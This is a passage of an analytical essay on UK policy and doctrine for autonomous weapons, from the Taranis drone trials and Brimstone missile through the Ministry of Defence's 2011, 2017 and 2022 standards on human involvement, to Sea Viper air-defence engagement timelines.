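The ministry's reply came before the third series of flights, which the BAE speakers had no permission to discuss, so it cannot show what happened in 2015. Nothing suggests that the policy had changed by then, and the ministry's 2016 statement suggests it had not. The reply also conflicts with *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an April 2016 briefing by the campaign group Article 36, which says Taranis had been testing autonomous capabilities "including target location and engagement". The group may have been counting the simulated attacks, which the drone flew by itself once it had approval.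 The ministry's reply is better evidence on whether a person had to approve an attack, because it answers that specific question and agrees with what the engineers said.

### Why a missile could choose and a drone could not

The ministry's reply did not mention Brimstone, so its reasons for treating the two differently have to be inferred. An obvious difference is that a drone is built to return and a missile is not. This makes no difference to people hit by mistake, but it does affect what the human decision covers. A crew that releases a Brimstone has decided to use force at that moment, in a place it has some information about. Launching a drone is not a decision to use force, since the drone may return without attacking anything. If software selected the targets, a person might never decide to attack.

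A commander could restore that decision by keeping the drone out of the search box until there was good reason to attack whatever tanks were inside. The drone would then operate much as Brimstone does in fire-and-forget mode. The distinction between a reusable aircraft and a munition therefore supports a rule about when to authorise a search, but it doesn't justify forbidding the aircraft to do what the munition is allowed to do.

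The length of the search is a better reason. Taranis flew for up to an hour, compared with about half a minute for a Brimstone, and an operational successor would stay up longer. Suppose a drone searches for 30 minutes, 60 times as long as the missile's whole flight, and passes vehicles at the same rate. With the invented figures used earlier for Brimstone, the missile wrongly accepts two of 40 civilian vehicles as targets. The drone would pass 2,400 and wrongly accept 120. A second look at each of those 120 would cut the number to six if the two looks were independent, but the same software would probably repeat its mistakes, as in a salvo of Brimstones.

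Human approval is also much easier to obtain for a drone's attack because there is more time. Brimstone passes a tank within seconds of detecting it, too soon to send an image to a person and wait for an answer, whereas a drone can circle while the person decides. The strongest practical argument for holding the drone to a stricter standard is that a person can take part without ruining the attack.

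The argument depends on the radio link. AIN reports that manoeuvres could block the line-of-sight signal between Taranis and its ground station, and an enemy would try to jam it. Transmitting can also reveal a stealthy aircraft. In a scenario BAE displayed in 2016, a drone stopped transmitting, found anti-aircraft missile sites and then renewed contact so that the commander could review the target and approve an attack. If it could not renew contact, a drone that needed approval would have to leave the sites alone. Commanders would be under most pressure to drop the approval requirement in that situation, with crewed aircraft waiting for a safe route.

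Neither the limits that people set nor the possibility of recall explains why Taranis was treated more strictly than Brimstone. Taranis had a box of airspace and preset target criteria, much as Brimstone has a search area and stored target types. Controllers could also order Taranis home or force it to land, whereas the Brimstone of 2005 had no data link. As long as its link worked, a drone that selected its own targets would have been at least as easy to restrain as the missile.

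Legal review also explains little about why the tests were not run, because the ministry objected that they would breach policy and said nothing about the law. It objected to laboratory work and to tests with an unarmed aircraft over what the flight test manager called a "sterile area", where a wrong selection could not have hurt anyone. According to Article 36, Britain was meanwhile arguing at the UN that legal reviews were a sufficient safeguard against autonomous weapons and that no new treaty was necessary. If reviews were sufficient, it is hard to see why the ministry ruled out a harmless test.

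The policy's wording is probably the best explanation. UNA-UK, a charity that promotes the United Nations, quotes the Defence Committee as saying that the policy allowed no "planned offensive systems" to have "the capability to prosecute targets without involving a human". Phalanx was defensive, and Brimstone was offensive but already in service. A successor to Taranis would have been both planned and offensive. This explains which weapons the policy covered, but not why an older weapon should be safer. The distinction also became harder to defend when the ministry later paid for new Brimstones that kept the old mode.

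The words "involving a human" can cover Brimstone in another way, since a crew chooses the search area and releases the missile. But someone also chose the box and the criteria for Taranis. If setting limits beforehand counted as human involvement, a test of autonomous selection within those limits would not have broken the policy. The ministry must therefore have required more human involvement for the drone, probably a decision about the particular object.

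Public image may have contributed to the decision. A pilotless stealth jet named after a god of thunder looks more like the "killer robot" people fear than a 50 kg missile under the wing of a crewed aircraft does, and by 2014 campaigners were pressing for a ban on killer robots. Concern about image would explain caution about the drone and indifference to the missile, but no document shows that it influenced the decision.

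These reasons make a fair case for requiring approval whenever a drone attacks and the link is working. The case against testing is much weaker. The ministry could have learned more about whether to trust software with target selection from flying an unarmed aircraft over an empty range than from Sebha. It is reasonable to object that people tend to find uses for a capability once it is proven, and that a ban on development is easier to check than a promise about use, but the ministry did not apply that reasoning to Brimstone.

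### Drone Wars UK's criticism

In a 2018 report, Burt used Taranis as a leading example of British work towards lethal autonomous drones. He wrote that the drone "appears to have the capacity to identify and attack targets autonomously". He based this on Marrison's remark that the rules could change and on press reports about what might be required in future. Neither shows that Taranis had software to do this, and the ministry's 2014 reply indicates that nobody had tested such software. Burt also placed Taranis under "autonomous system" on a scale of autonomy, but with a question mark, which seems about right.

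Burt's criticism of the ministry's definitions is stronger. Under its doctrine, a system counted as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent", which he took to mean that it needed something close to human abilities. Britain could then truthfully say that it had no fully autonomous weapons while developing drones that selected and attacked targets by following rules. Drone Wars UK's summary, *Off the Leash* (2018), reports an accusation of "sleight of hand" and argues that such a futuristic definition places no limit on what the ministry might develop in the short and medium term. The 2014 reply partly answers this. Taranis fell well short of understanding intent, but policy still stopped the ministry from testing target selection, so in that case at least the ministry applied a stricter rule than its definition required.

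Burt also argued that drones develop incrementally, so a software upgrade could make a remotely controlled aircraft autonomous. The trials are evidence for this, because much of the attack sequence already ran without a pilot. Burt wanted the government to publish a yearly list of the military autonomy research it funds and to make a binding commitment never to use fully autonomous weapons.

In The Independent's *UK government developing flying 'killer robots', investigation reveals*, a ministry spokesperson responded that there was no intent to develop weapons "that operate entirely without human input", and that British weapons would always be under human control. This did not address the criticism, because a drone that people program, launch and send to a search area has plenty of human input even if nobody sees what it attacks.

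### From Taranis to later combat drones

The most direct successor to Taranis was meant to be Anglo-French. In July 2014 the two governments agreed a £120 million study that drew on Taranis and Neuron, and its subjects included ethics. BAE's chief engineer on Taranis called having a "man-in-the-loop" an important aspect of it. In March 2016 the governments promised about $1 billion each for the next phase, with demonstrators due by 2025. Britain has since moved its efforts to Tempest, a crewed fighter, and to Autonomous Collaborative Platforms, drones meant to work with crewed aircraft. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* lists both among the ministry's programmes that involve AI.

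BAE and QinetiQ, which built the autonomy for Taranis, agreed in September 2023 to work together again, on drones that operate with crewed aircraft. Janes reports that their trials will inform the design of a class of Autonomous Collaborative Platforms. Janes (2024) also describes a BAE concept for a stealthy drone with two internal bays and a possible attack role. No public source shows that either project uses target-recognition software from Taranis.

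BAE's concept drone is "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose, which puts it somewhere between an aircraft and a munition. If the ministry treated Taranis more strictly because it was an aircraft rather than a munition, it will need another basis for deciding how to treat drones like this one. The person giving approval may also change, as BAE was already asking in 2016 whether the leader of a Typhoon formation might take control of a drone. The Taranis mission commander worked on the ground with ten colleagues and oversaw a single aircraft. A Typhoon pilot would have to judge the image while flying a fighter, possibly under attack and perhaps with several drones awaiting approval at once.

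## Official policy from "automated" weapons to "human involvement", 2011 to 2022

*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) divided machines into automated and autonomous ones, and the Ministry of Defence relied on that distinction for the next eleven years. By the paper's definitions, Phalanx, Brimstone and Taranis were all automated. The official who explained in 2014 why nobody had tested target selection on Taranis referred the enquirer to this paper. In June 2022 the ministry adopted a different test, which depends on what people do and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is.

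### The doctrine note of 2011

The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the ministry's in-house think tank, wrote the document as a Joint Doctrine Note. The retired RAF officer Ian Shields explained in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the RAF's journal, that such notes get less rigorous checking than formal doctrine so that they can appear quickly. The centre said that it wanted to "energise debate" and was not describing a consensus. The note is franker and less consistent than the doctrine that replaced it.

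It defines an automated system as one that responds to its sensors by following fixed rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. The centre said such a system would in effect be "self-aware", with a grasp of its situation equal to a person's. No aircraft in service or in development met that description. The centre expected later machines with very complex rules to look autonomous, but wanted people to keep calling them automated as long as they followed rules and lacked human understanding.

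It also warned that companies might call a system autonomous when the armed forces would not. This helps to explain why publicity for Taranis advertised "full autonomy" for an aircraft that was only automated in the ministry's terms.

The definitions applied to unmanned aircraft, and the centre excluded anything designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not to return, so the doctrine did not cover Brimstone. This put in writing the distinction between a drone and a munition, which seemed to matter so much in the treatment of Taranis. But the centre offered the distinction as a way of sorting equipment and gave no reason why a missile should be freer than a drone to choose its target.

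The centre called Phalanx and its land version, C-RAM, "fully automated" weapons that had entered service after legal review, and said they were in use in Afghanistan. It said compliance with the law of armed conflict was easier to show because there was "insufficient time for a human initiated response". It also said the damage that incoming fire could do if C-RAM was not in automatic mode justified any collateral damage the gun was expected to cause.

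This argument is sound for a mortar bomb, which is hard to mistake for anything else. But lack of time only excuses skipping the human check and does not make the target lawful. A friendly jet flying straight at a ship also leaves little time for a check.

At sea, "insufficient time" is also too strong for the slower missiles. By the earlier figures, Phalanx would lose nearly two-thirds of its useful rounds if it waited three seconds for a person to agree. That is probably a good reason to use automatic mode, but a person could still respond in time.

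The centre did not say when lawyers had reviewed Phalanx. Britain bought the gun in 1982 but did not ratify Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review new weapons, until 1998. The review may have taken place long after the purchase or covered only the land version. The centre's legal team carries out these reviews, so the centre's remarks on the law had some authority inside the ministry.

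### "Only a small technical step"

The note describes a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. If the supervisor then authorises an attack, the centre wrote, it is legally no different from an attack by a crewed aircraft. Trials of Taranis over Woomera three years later followed a similar procedure. The centre added that "it would be only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensor data without seeking authorisation, and that "this would be entirely legal" if its software assessed the legal principles properly and the rules of engagement were satisfied.

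The centre accepted that this condition would be hard to meet. Telling civilians from fighters and weighing civilian harm against military advantage both require judgement, and a machine would probably need artificial intelligence to do either. Most estimates put such artificial intelligence five to fifteen years away. But some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to distinguish and few other objects were nearby. Data from Brimstone and from ALARM, a missile that homes in on enemy radars, would apply directly in those settings but be much less useful in crowded cities or coastal waters.

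In 2011 the ministry's doctrine writers were treating Brimstone as a technical precedent for drones that attack by themselves, but not as a policy precedent. They wrote that the ministry had no intention of developing systems that operated "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". This fits the refusal to test target selection on Taranis, which was justified by policy, without mention of the law.

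The centre's remarks on responsibility have held up better than its definitions. It said that the last person to authorise an activity was legally responsible for it, on the assumption that the weapon would behave predictably afterwards. It added that predictability probably falls as the mission and surroundings become more complex. Someone would therefore have to supervise a long mission in a complex setting, using a two-way data link to the aircraft. By this reasoning, the human role depends on how long a weapon operates and where. A Brimstone without a data link would be tolerable for half a minute over an empty desert, but much less so over a busy road.

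The note contradicts itself on C-RAM, which it calls "fully automated" and then, a few pages later in the chapter on ethics, gives as an example of an autonomous weapon. The centre also wrote that having a human in the loop had until then been a legal requirement, "which we now see being eroded", and urged Britain to "establish quickly a clear policy on what will constitute acceptable machine behaviour". According to Drone Wars UK's *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin*, the press coverage so alarmed the ministry that it took the note off its website for six months.

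### Lord Astor's answers, 2013 and 2014

Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, gave a more cautious account in the House of Lords on 26 March 2013. Asked for the policy on deploying autonomous weapons, he said that Britain had no fully autonomous ones and that nobody was likely to have them for many years, "if at all". He conceded that there were "a limited number of naval defensive systems that could operate in automatic mode", but said that naval personnel would always be involved in setting the parameters.

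He did not name the systems, though Phalanx fits the description. He said that crews could use the mode, but not that they did. Even so, he told Parliament more than Al Carns did in 2026, when Carns would neither confirm nor deny that crews use Phalanx in this way.

Unlike most critics, Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the navy, was worried because he thought Astor had implied that Britain was giving up on autonomous defences against missiles, aircraft and torpedoes. He saw "considerable merit" in such defences, even with a manual override. Astor replied that an automatic system reacts to a few stimuli in the same way each time, as a car's gearbox changes gear at a certain speed. A fully autonomous system, he said, would use artificial intelligence to make high-level decisions from very complex inputs, and its behaviour might not be predictable in detail. He did not say whether development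 would continue, but promised that the operation of weapons "will always—always—be under human control".

The gearbox comparison describes a fixed rule fairly but is misleading about what happens when a weapon applies one, because a predictable rule gives a predictable result only if somebody also knows what the sensor will detect. A gearbox responds to the car it is in, and its errors are seldom fatal. Phalanx responds to whatever is in the sky, and in 1991 the Phalanx on USS Jarrett responded to chaff from a friendly ship. The problem is greater with Brimstone, since a crew can know the seeker's rules perfectly and still not know which vehicle it will select.

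Astor's two statements are consistent only if setting parameters counts as human control. That position is reasonable, but he did not argue for it, and the campaign group Article 36 rejected it. Its paper *Killer Robots*, written after the exchange, welcomed the word "always" but pointed out that somebody would set parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon. The paper called for meaningful human control over each individual attack, which would require adequate information about the target area and the reasons for attacking an object, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability for the result.

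Requiring a human action for each attack would probably restrict Phalanx more than Brimstone, although most people would worry more about Brimstone. The group accepted that one attack might include several objects. A Brimstone salvo against a tank column in open desert might therefore meet the requirement, if the crew had good enough information about the area, because a person starts each attack by releasing the missiles. Phalanx in automatic mode would be less likely to meet it, because it can begin an attack hours after anyone last touched the controls. The requirement is a good way to prevent open-ended permission to fire, but it does less to prevent a well-informed crew from hitting the wrong vehicle.

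In November 2014 Astor gave a written answer that appears to promise more than his speech had. He said that in British operations a person assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons, according to *Autonomous Weapons* (2014) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. He added that people also acquired the targets, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, and even there "a human is required to authorise weapons release".

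That is true of Phalanx in manual mode. In automatic mode it is true only if switching the mode on counts as authorising every later shot, and most readers would not understand it that way. The 2011 doctrine, still in force at the time, had justified automatic mode on the ground that a person could not respond quickly enough.

The list of exceptions omits Brimstone, the most important British example of a weapon acquiring its own target. Three years earlier, the RAF had fired about two dozen Brimstones at Sebha and let their radars select the vehicles. Astor may have been describing only current operations, or counting the whole concentration of armour as one target that people had assessed. He also said that the government was working with interested parties to define "meaningful human control". Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control* criticised the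 government's position for allowing such weapons to be developed later.

### The 2017 doctrine

In August 2017 the doctrine centre replaced its note with formal doctrine, the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017). The new doctrine kept the note's definitions of "automated" and "autonomous" almost word for word, including the test of understanding "higher-level intent". It also explained that the definitions mattered because British policy on autonomous weapons and Britain's interpretation of international law were tied to them.

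The 2017 text lists Phalanx under "existing automated systems". In it, the centre repeated the argument about lack of time and reassured readers that the automatic modes of Phalanx and C-RAM are "designed only to destroy incoming rockets in self-defence, using self-destruct rounds". This describes the land version, whereas the naval gun fires solid darts and can engage aircraft as well as missiles. An officer or MP who relied on the text would have had no reason to ask whether Phalanx could engage crewed aircraft.

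The centre also cut the boldest part of the 2011 note. The doctrine still describes, in nearly the same words, a drone that searches an area and reports to a supervisor, but the passage now ends with the authorised attack. It omits the "small technical step" and the claim that this step would be "entirely legal". The cuts made the doctrine more consistent with the ministers' promises, but nothing suggests that the step had become technically harder.

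The centre wrote that Britain wanted more automation but no autonomy. It said commanders and politicians were unlikely to want machines that devised their own plans, since this would limit their own decisions. It called human control of weapons "an absolute guarantee" of oversight and accountability, and in the same chapter accepted automatic modes because "there is always a person involved in setting appropriate parameters". So by 2017, setting parameters already counted as enough human control for some defensive weapons. The centre did not say which parameters were appropriate, or whether the argument extended to offensive weapons.

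### Was the bar too high?

The main objection to the old definitions, which Burt raised about Taranis, is that they exclude every existing weapon without anyone having to examine how it works. A promise not to have autonomous weapons therefore restricts no existing weapon. The RAF could fire Brimstone into a crowded town without breaking the promise, because the missile would be no more capable of understanding there than in the desert.

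Watts told the Lords in 2023 that the test had set a very high and possibly unattainable technical bar, and that it differed from the definitions many other states used. In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had also called the British definition "clearly out of step" and wanted it changed within eight months, as Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reported. The government replied that states at the UN had not yet agreed on a definition. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, found this "beyond disappointment". In a November debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), he argued that the UN experts had already had ample time and that the time for discussion was over.

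International disagreement over definitions was a poor reason for the UK to keep an outlying one. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared official definitions in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* and found that each emphasises different aspects of these weapons, and so leads to a different approach to the ethical and legal problems, whereas a definition that emphasises a weapon's capacity to understand directs attention to weapons nobody can build.

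The old definitions also left a gap between automated and autonomous systems. Software trained on thousands of images to recognise military vehicles, for example, fits the definition of an automated system badly, because nobody wrote its rules in advance and its output can be hard to predict. It isn't autonomous either, because it does not understand higher-level intent. The centre's 2011 advice would probably have classed it as automated by default, alongside a gun that reacts to speed and heading. This was a serious weakness, because software of this kind was the most likely to go into new weapons.

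The distinction does have some merit. A machine that follows fixed rules is easier to test and review than one that devises its own course of action, which might do something its commander never considered. A commander who knows the rules can also more fairly answer for the result. Definitions based on function have drawbacks too. One witness later told UK Parliament that hers would cover air defences on warships, and even mines as a very rudimentary case. A government that promised to have no autonomous weapons under that definition would have to give up its last defence against missiles or make exceptions.

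Adopting the American definition, as Watts recommended, would still have left Brimstone's status unclear. Phalanx in automatic mode would count as autonomous, because it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. But the Americans have a separate "semi-autonomous" category, which Watts says includes homing munitions used against target categories chosen beforehand. Brimstone might well belong there when it is sent to find tanks in a set area.

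The case for the distinction justifies treating fixed rules differently from open-ended planning, but not drawing the line at human understanding and exempting everything below it from further scrutiny. The centre itself had written that predictability depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. If so, a policy has to address where and for how long people let the machine act, which the old definitions did not do.

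The ministry changed its position gradually. In a May 2018 concept note on human-machine teaming, it showed what Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) called "welcome flexibility", probably under pressure from campaigners and the Lords. Moyes (2020), in *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response*, found that British statements at the UN already strongly emphasised human control over systems that apply force based on sensor data. The ministry still insisted that existing law was sufficient.

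### The text of June 2022

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* deals with weapons on one page and in an annex. Its main requirement for them is "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The Ministry of Defence says this "could mean" either real-time supervision or control through the weapon's "operational parameters".

The rule applies to any weapon that can "identify, select and attack" targets, whether or not it understands anything. Phalanx in automatic mode and Brimstone in fire-and-forget mode both do all three, so the wording covers them. However, the phrase appears in a paper about artificial intelligence, and the ministry did not say whether it meant to include older weapons. It defined AI as technologies that let machines do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, which is broad enough that a seeker that recognises tanks could qualify.

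"Involvement" is weaker than the "control" that Astor promised, because a person can be involved in an attack without being able to stop it. The ministry does use "control" for the second option. In the annex, it strengthens the phrase to "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" but does not define either adjective.

The most important word is "or", because it lets a weapon meet the standard through either supervision or parameters, and neither requires a person to approve the particular target. The standard therefore does not include Astor's 2014 assurance that a person authorises every release, unless switching on a weapon counts as authorising what it does later. "Could mean" loosens the standard further because it introduces examples rather than a minimum.

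The restriction depends almost entirely on what "context-appropriate" means. The ministry says it will consider the degree of autonomy and the type of human control case by case, as systematically as it conducts legal reviews of new weapons. It does not say who decides, what they must consider or whether anyone will publish the result. Watts made a similar complaint about the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which he called ambiguous and possibly elastic.

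The ministry's example of ship defences that open fire faster than a human could react repeats the old argument for Phalanx, but with a faster missile. Whether a person is too slow depends on how early the ship detects the missile as well as on how fast it flies. A hypersonic weapon travels at at least five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 km a second near sea level. At that speed, a missile first detected at 5.5 km, as it might be by the original Phalanx, would arrive in just over three seconds. Phalanx needs about three seconds to react to a new target, so even the gun would probably be too late. If the radar detected the same missile at 50 km, the ship would have about 29 seconds, which is enough for a trained person to agree to fire, though not to investigate much.

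The example also justifies setting parameters in advance only when there is no time for supervision, but the standard allows it in other cases too. A Brimstone crew often has half a minute and a laser to guide the missile, yet could meet the standard by programming a search area and letting the missile choose a target. Lack of time was the reason for accepting particular defensive guns in 2011 and 2017, but in 2022 the ministry used it to illustrate a general rule that also covers attacks on land, where time may not be short.

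Elsewhere the ministry says that a more autonomous weapon is not necessarily more capable, and it makes teams of people and machines its default. It also says that speed and accuracy usually do not require giving AI "problematic levels of discretion or judgement".

### Annex C and the ethical principles

Annex C sets out the ministry's position on lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry says AI can give weapons "some measure of autonomy", which it describes as deciding and acting to achieve goals within set limits. This is a much lower bar than understanding intent, and it makes autonomy a matter of degree. The ministry considers it unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement.

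The ministry adds that using such a weapon could not satisfy the basic principles of the law of armed conflict. This may be compatible with the 2011 view that a drone firing without human authority could be "entirely legal", though it seems to reverse it. People would have set the 2011 drone's area and target type, so they might have been suitably involved by the 2022 standard.

The ministry also opposes the creation and use of systems without human involvement "throughout their lifecycle". This could mean that people must be involved at every stage, including the attack, or that officials may judge human involvement over the weapon's whole life. The second reading is less strict, because careful design and testing could make up for a limited human role when the weapon fires. It also seems closer to what the ministry meant, since the ministry allows control through parameters alone.

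The ethical principles that accompany the policy require officials responsible for a system to state how people control it and the limits of that control. Officials must not accept a system unless they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. The ministry also calls for performance thresholds and regular reliability checks. Applied to Brimstone, this would seem to require a limit on how often the seeker may accept the wrong vehicle, but the public accounts of its trials never mention one. The principles cover AI-enabled systems in general, including administrative ones, and contain no figures.

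The ministry consulted more than 100 experts on these principles over 18 months and set up an ethics panel that included Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Mariarosaria Taddeo. It did not involve the panel in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons, where the panel's advice would have been most relevant.

### What changed

The table applies the old and new tests to weapons in the modes that matter. The last row is hypothetical.

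| Weapon and mode | Doctrine of 2011 and 2017 | Standard of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | Automated, and lawful because a person would be too slow | Acceptable if the settings and supervision suit the circumstances |
| Brimstone, fire-and-forget | Outside the doctrine, but automated by the same test | Acceptable if the search area and target types suit the circumstances |
| Drone like Taranis, with a person approving each target | Automated | Acceptable if the approval is suitable for the circumstances |
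| The same drone, without approval | Still automated, but against policy even to test | Acceptable if its area and target criteria suit the circumstances |

The new test has the clear advantage of being based on the human role in an attack, so a weapon no longer escapes scrutiny just because its technology is simple. Phalanx, running the same software, could pass in the open sea and fail beside a busy airport.

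The policy became looser in another respect. In 2014 the ministry would not let engineers test autonomous target selection in a laboratory. In 2022 it promised to explore ambitious options instead of "filtering out ideas or concepts when they are still on the drawing board". The earlier policy ruled out a successor to Taranis that picked its own targets inside a defined block of airspace. The ministry would now decide according to the circumstances, and might still reject such an aircraft. The change has some merit because it could allow the tests that the ministry ruled out for Taranis, but it replaced a rule that outsiders could understand with judgements that they cannot check.

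For existing weapons, the policy changed mostly in wording. Crews had set Phalanx's parameters for decades, and ministers had accepted this as human control since at least 2013. The ministry now wrote the practice into a general standard that was not limited to defensive use.

The old vocabulary remained in use for a time. The ministry withdrew its 2017 doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, in favour of *UK Air Power*, according to the government's page for the 2017 document. Watts found that *UK Air Power*, updated in November 2022, still denied that Britain had "armed autonomous aircraft systems". He asked the ministry to clarify the claim because the British forces had ordered Switchblade 300, a small drone that crashes into its target. Its maker says that a person must approve each strike, but also that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

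### First reactions

Article 36 and other British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed part of the change. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, they were glad that the ministry had dropped the "sci-fi-esque" language about higher-level intent, which had drawn attention away from weapons close to production. They were also glad that the ministry now accepted that limits should be based on ethics as well as law.

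They complained that the ministry had not drawn it. "Context-appropriate human involvement" could mean "almost anything", they wrote, and the public was being told to leave the decision to the military. They wanted the policy to mention control over how long and across what area a weapon operates, and an understanding of what makes it attack, including what it might attack by mistake. They also asked whether Britain would allow machines to identify and fire on people automatically, which the policy does not address.

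These omissions matter because whether fire-and-forget Brimstone is a reasonable weapon or a reckless one depends on limits of area and time. The ministry's "operational parameters" presumably include both, but it did not require anyone to set them narrowly or to know how often the seeker misidentifies a lorry as a tank. No single limit would suit both a ship at sea and a jet over a desert, but the ministry could have required limits of area and time in every case and left the figures to commanders.

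The campaigners also objected that Britain still refused to support a new treaty, but they saw one advantage in the policy's vagueness, which was that little in it would stop Britain from joining a treaty process led by others. Britain had defended its own definition of these weapons for a decade, but it later told a UN meeting, in the United Kingdom's *Characterization of LAWS*, that it preferred to describe their features because definitions risk "drawing arbitrary lines".

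In September 2022 a member of the Lords asked whether officers would get guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. The defence minister Baroness Goldie replied that officials and military colleagues were "exploring processes" to put the policy into effect, which would include "further elaboration" of context-appropriate human involvement (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). She gave no date and did not promise to publish the result. She also said that legal reviews feed into the usage instructions for each weapon, so that people understand the limits of lawful and responsible use. Those instructions may contain the limits that the campaigners found missing, but the ones for Phalanx and Brimstone are not public.

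## Sea Viper: long-range air defence and its use in the Red Sea, 2009 to the present

Sea Viper is the main weapon of the Royal Navy's six Type 45 destroyers, which were built to defend other ships against air attack. Its missiles can hit an aircraft or missile up to 75 miles (120 km) away. Phalanx is the last layer of defence behind Sea Viper. British crews have publicly described who ordered Sea Viper to be fired in combat, but nobody has done so for the British Phalanx at sea.

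Britain, France and Italy jointly developed the system as the Principal Anti-Air Missile System, and the Royal Navy renamed its version Sea Viper in 2009. Britain had left a joint project to build the ships that would carry it in 1999, but stayed in the missile programme. The British version has a more powerful radar than the French and Italian one, according to the National Audit Office's *Providing Anti-Air Warfare Capability* (2009).

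### Radars, command system and missiles

Each destroyer has two main radars. The large black slab towards the stern is the long-range radar, which searches for distant aircraft. Sampson, in the ball on top of the mast, steers its beams electronically, so it can search, track many objects and guide missiles at the same time. The auditors gave Sampson's range as 250 km, while the Royal Navy's *Daring Class* gives it as more than 250 miles, or 400 km. The difference matters little for a missile skimming the sea, because neither radar can detect it until it is much closer.

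The radars feed a command system, which keeps a running record, or "track", of each object's position, height, speed and heading. The ministry required the ship to follow 1,000 airborne objects at once, with 500 arriving or leaving every hour, or about one every seven seconds. No team could study each of them, so software has to pick out the ones that need a person's attention.

The National Audit Office lists nine key requirements, including the probability that ships within 6.5 km of the destroyer escape being hit. The figure is secret. As with Brimstone, none of the published requirements limits how often the system may mistake a friendly or civilian aircraft for a threat.

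Sea Viper fires two versions of the Aster missile. Aster 15 reaches about 30 km and Aster 30 about 120 km. Both have the same upper stage, or dart, and differ mainly in the size of the booster. The dart has its own radar seeker and steers with small thrusters as well as fins, which Think Defence's *Sea Viper (ASTER)* says makes it unusually agile. A destroyer carries up to 48 missiles upright in a silo near the bow. The ship can launch eight in under ten seconds and guide 16 at once.

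### From detection to impact

The table lists the steps of an engagement in order. The last column comes from the crews' accounts, except for the entry on assigning missiles, which is an inference.

| Step | What the equipment does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A radar registers an echo | Watch the displays |
| Track | Software joins successive echoes into a track | Follow and report the tracks that matter |
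| Identify | Software supplies speed, height, heading and other clues | Judge whether the object is a threat |
| Rank | Software evaluates the threats | Choose which target to engage |
| Assign missiles | Software works out an engagement plan | Probably accept or change the plan |
| Launch | The silo fires the missile | An officer decides and an operator launches |
| Guide in mid-course | Sampson follows the target while the ship sends the missile updates | Watch |
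| Home | The missile's seeker finds the target and steers into it | Assess whether the missile has destroyed it |

Software detects, tracks and ranks targets, and it also guides the missiles, which a person could not do. The ranking and planning software is called Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment. People in the operations room judge the identity of a target and order the launch.

Aster's seeker locks on after launch, as Brimstone's does in fire-and-forget mode, but it has far less scope for locking on to the wrong object, because Aster flies to a point where the ship's radar has just located one chosen object. If the last radar update is a second old, a target travelling at 300 metres a second has moved 300 metres, so there should be little else nearby for the seeker to detect. The risk of locking on to the wrong aircraft is greater when a friendly fighter is chasing the target closely.

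### Is there an automatic mode?

No public British account documents a mode in which Sea Viper launches missiles without a human order, but the Ministry of Defence has not said that no such mode exists.

Some evidence suggests that such a mode exists. When Lord Astor conceded in 2013 that some naval defences had an automatic mode, he did not exclude Sea Viper, though he may have meant only Phalanx and Goalkeeper. Sea Viper's launch rate of eight missiles in ten seconds also suggests an automatic mode, because it is too fast for anyone to consider each launch separately. However, an officer could order the whole salvo at once and let the software time the launches, which would still be a human order against targets that somebody had seen.

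Sea Viper was designed to counter mass attacks by fast missiles, so it probably doesn't require a person to approve every launch. That is an inference from the design, however, and all the detailed accounts of its use describe people choosing to fire.

### How much warning a crew gets

A radar cannot see round the curve of the Earth. The distance from a height h to the horizon is √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, engineers use a radius one-third larger than the real one. With the distance in kilometres and heights in metres, this gives:

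distance ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

For a radar 30 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, the radar horizon is about 32 km. The table also includes a propeller drone for comparison, with an assumed height and speed.

| Target | Height | Speed | Crosses the radar horizon at | Time to reach the ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 100 m | 50 m/s | 64 km | 21 minutes |
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 5 m | 300 m/s | 32 km | 106 seconds |
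| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 5 m | 1,000 m/s | 32 km | 32 seconds |

These are upper limits, since the radar may not detect a small object immediately. The crew also has to fire early enough for Aster to reach the target. If Aster averages 1,000 metres a second and cannot hit anything closer than 3 km, the crew must launch within 93 seconds of the slower missile's appearance, or within 26 seconds of the faster one's.

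If they want five seconds to check whether the first shot has worked before firing a second, they must fire the first within 83 seconds or 10 seconds respectively. Firing two missiles together would give them 16 more seconds against the supersonic missile, but it would use a second Aster that might not be needed. Each Aster costs more than £1 million, according to the BBC's *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks*.

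Nobody has published how long a Sea Viper team needs to assess a threat. The closest figure comes from a BBC reporter who was aboard HMS Diamond in early 2024 when Houthi forces in Yemen launched ballistic missiles. The crew had about two minutes after each launch to work out whether the missile threatened their ship or a nearby merchant vessel. The executive officer, Martyn Harris, said this could "feel a bit intense". On that evidence, a drilled team could probably make a real judgement about a subsonic missile in a minute and a half. In the 10 to 26 seconds available against a supersonic missile, they could accept the software's recommendation but investigate very little.

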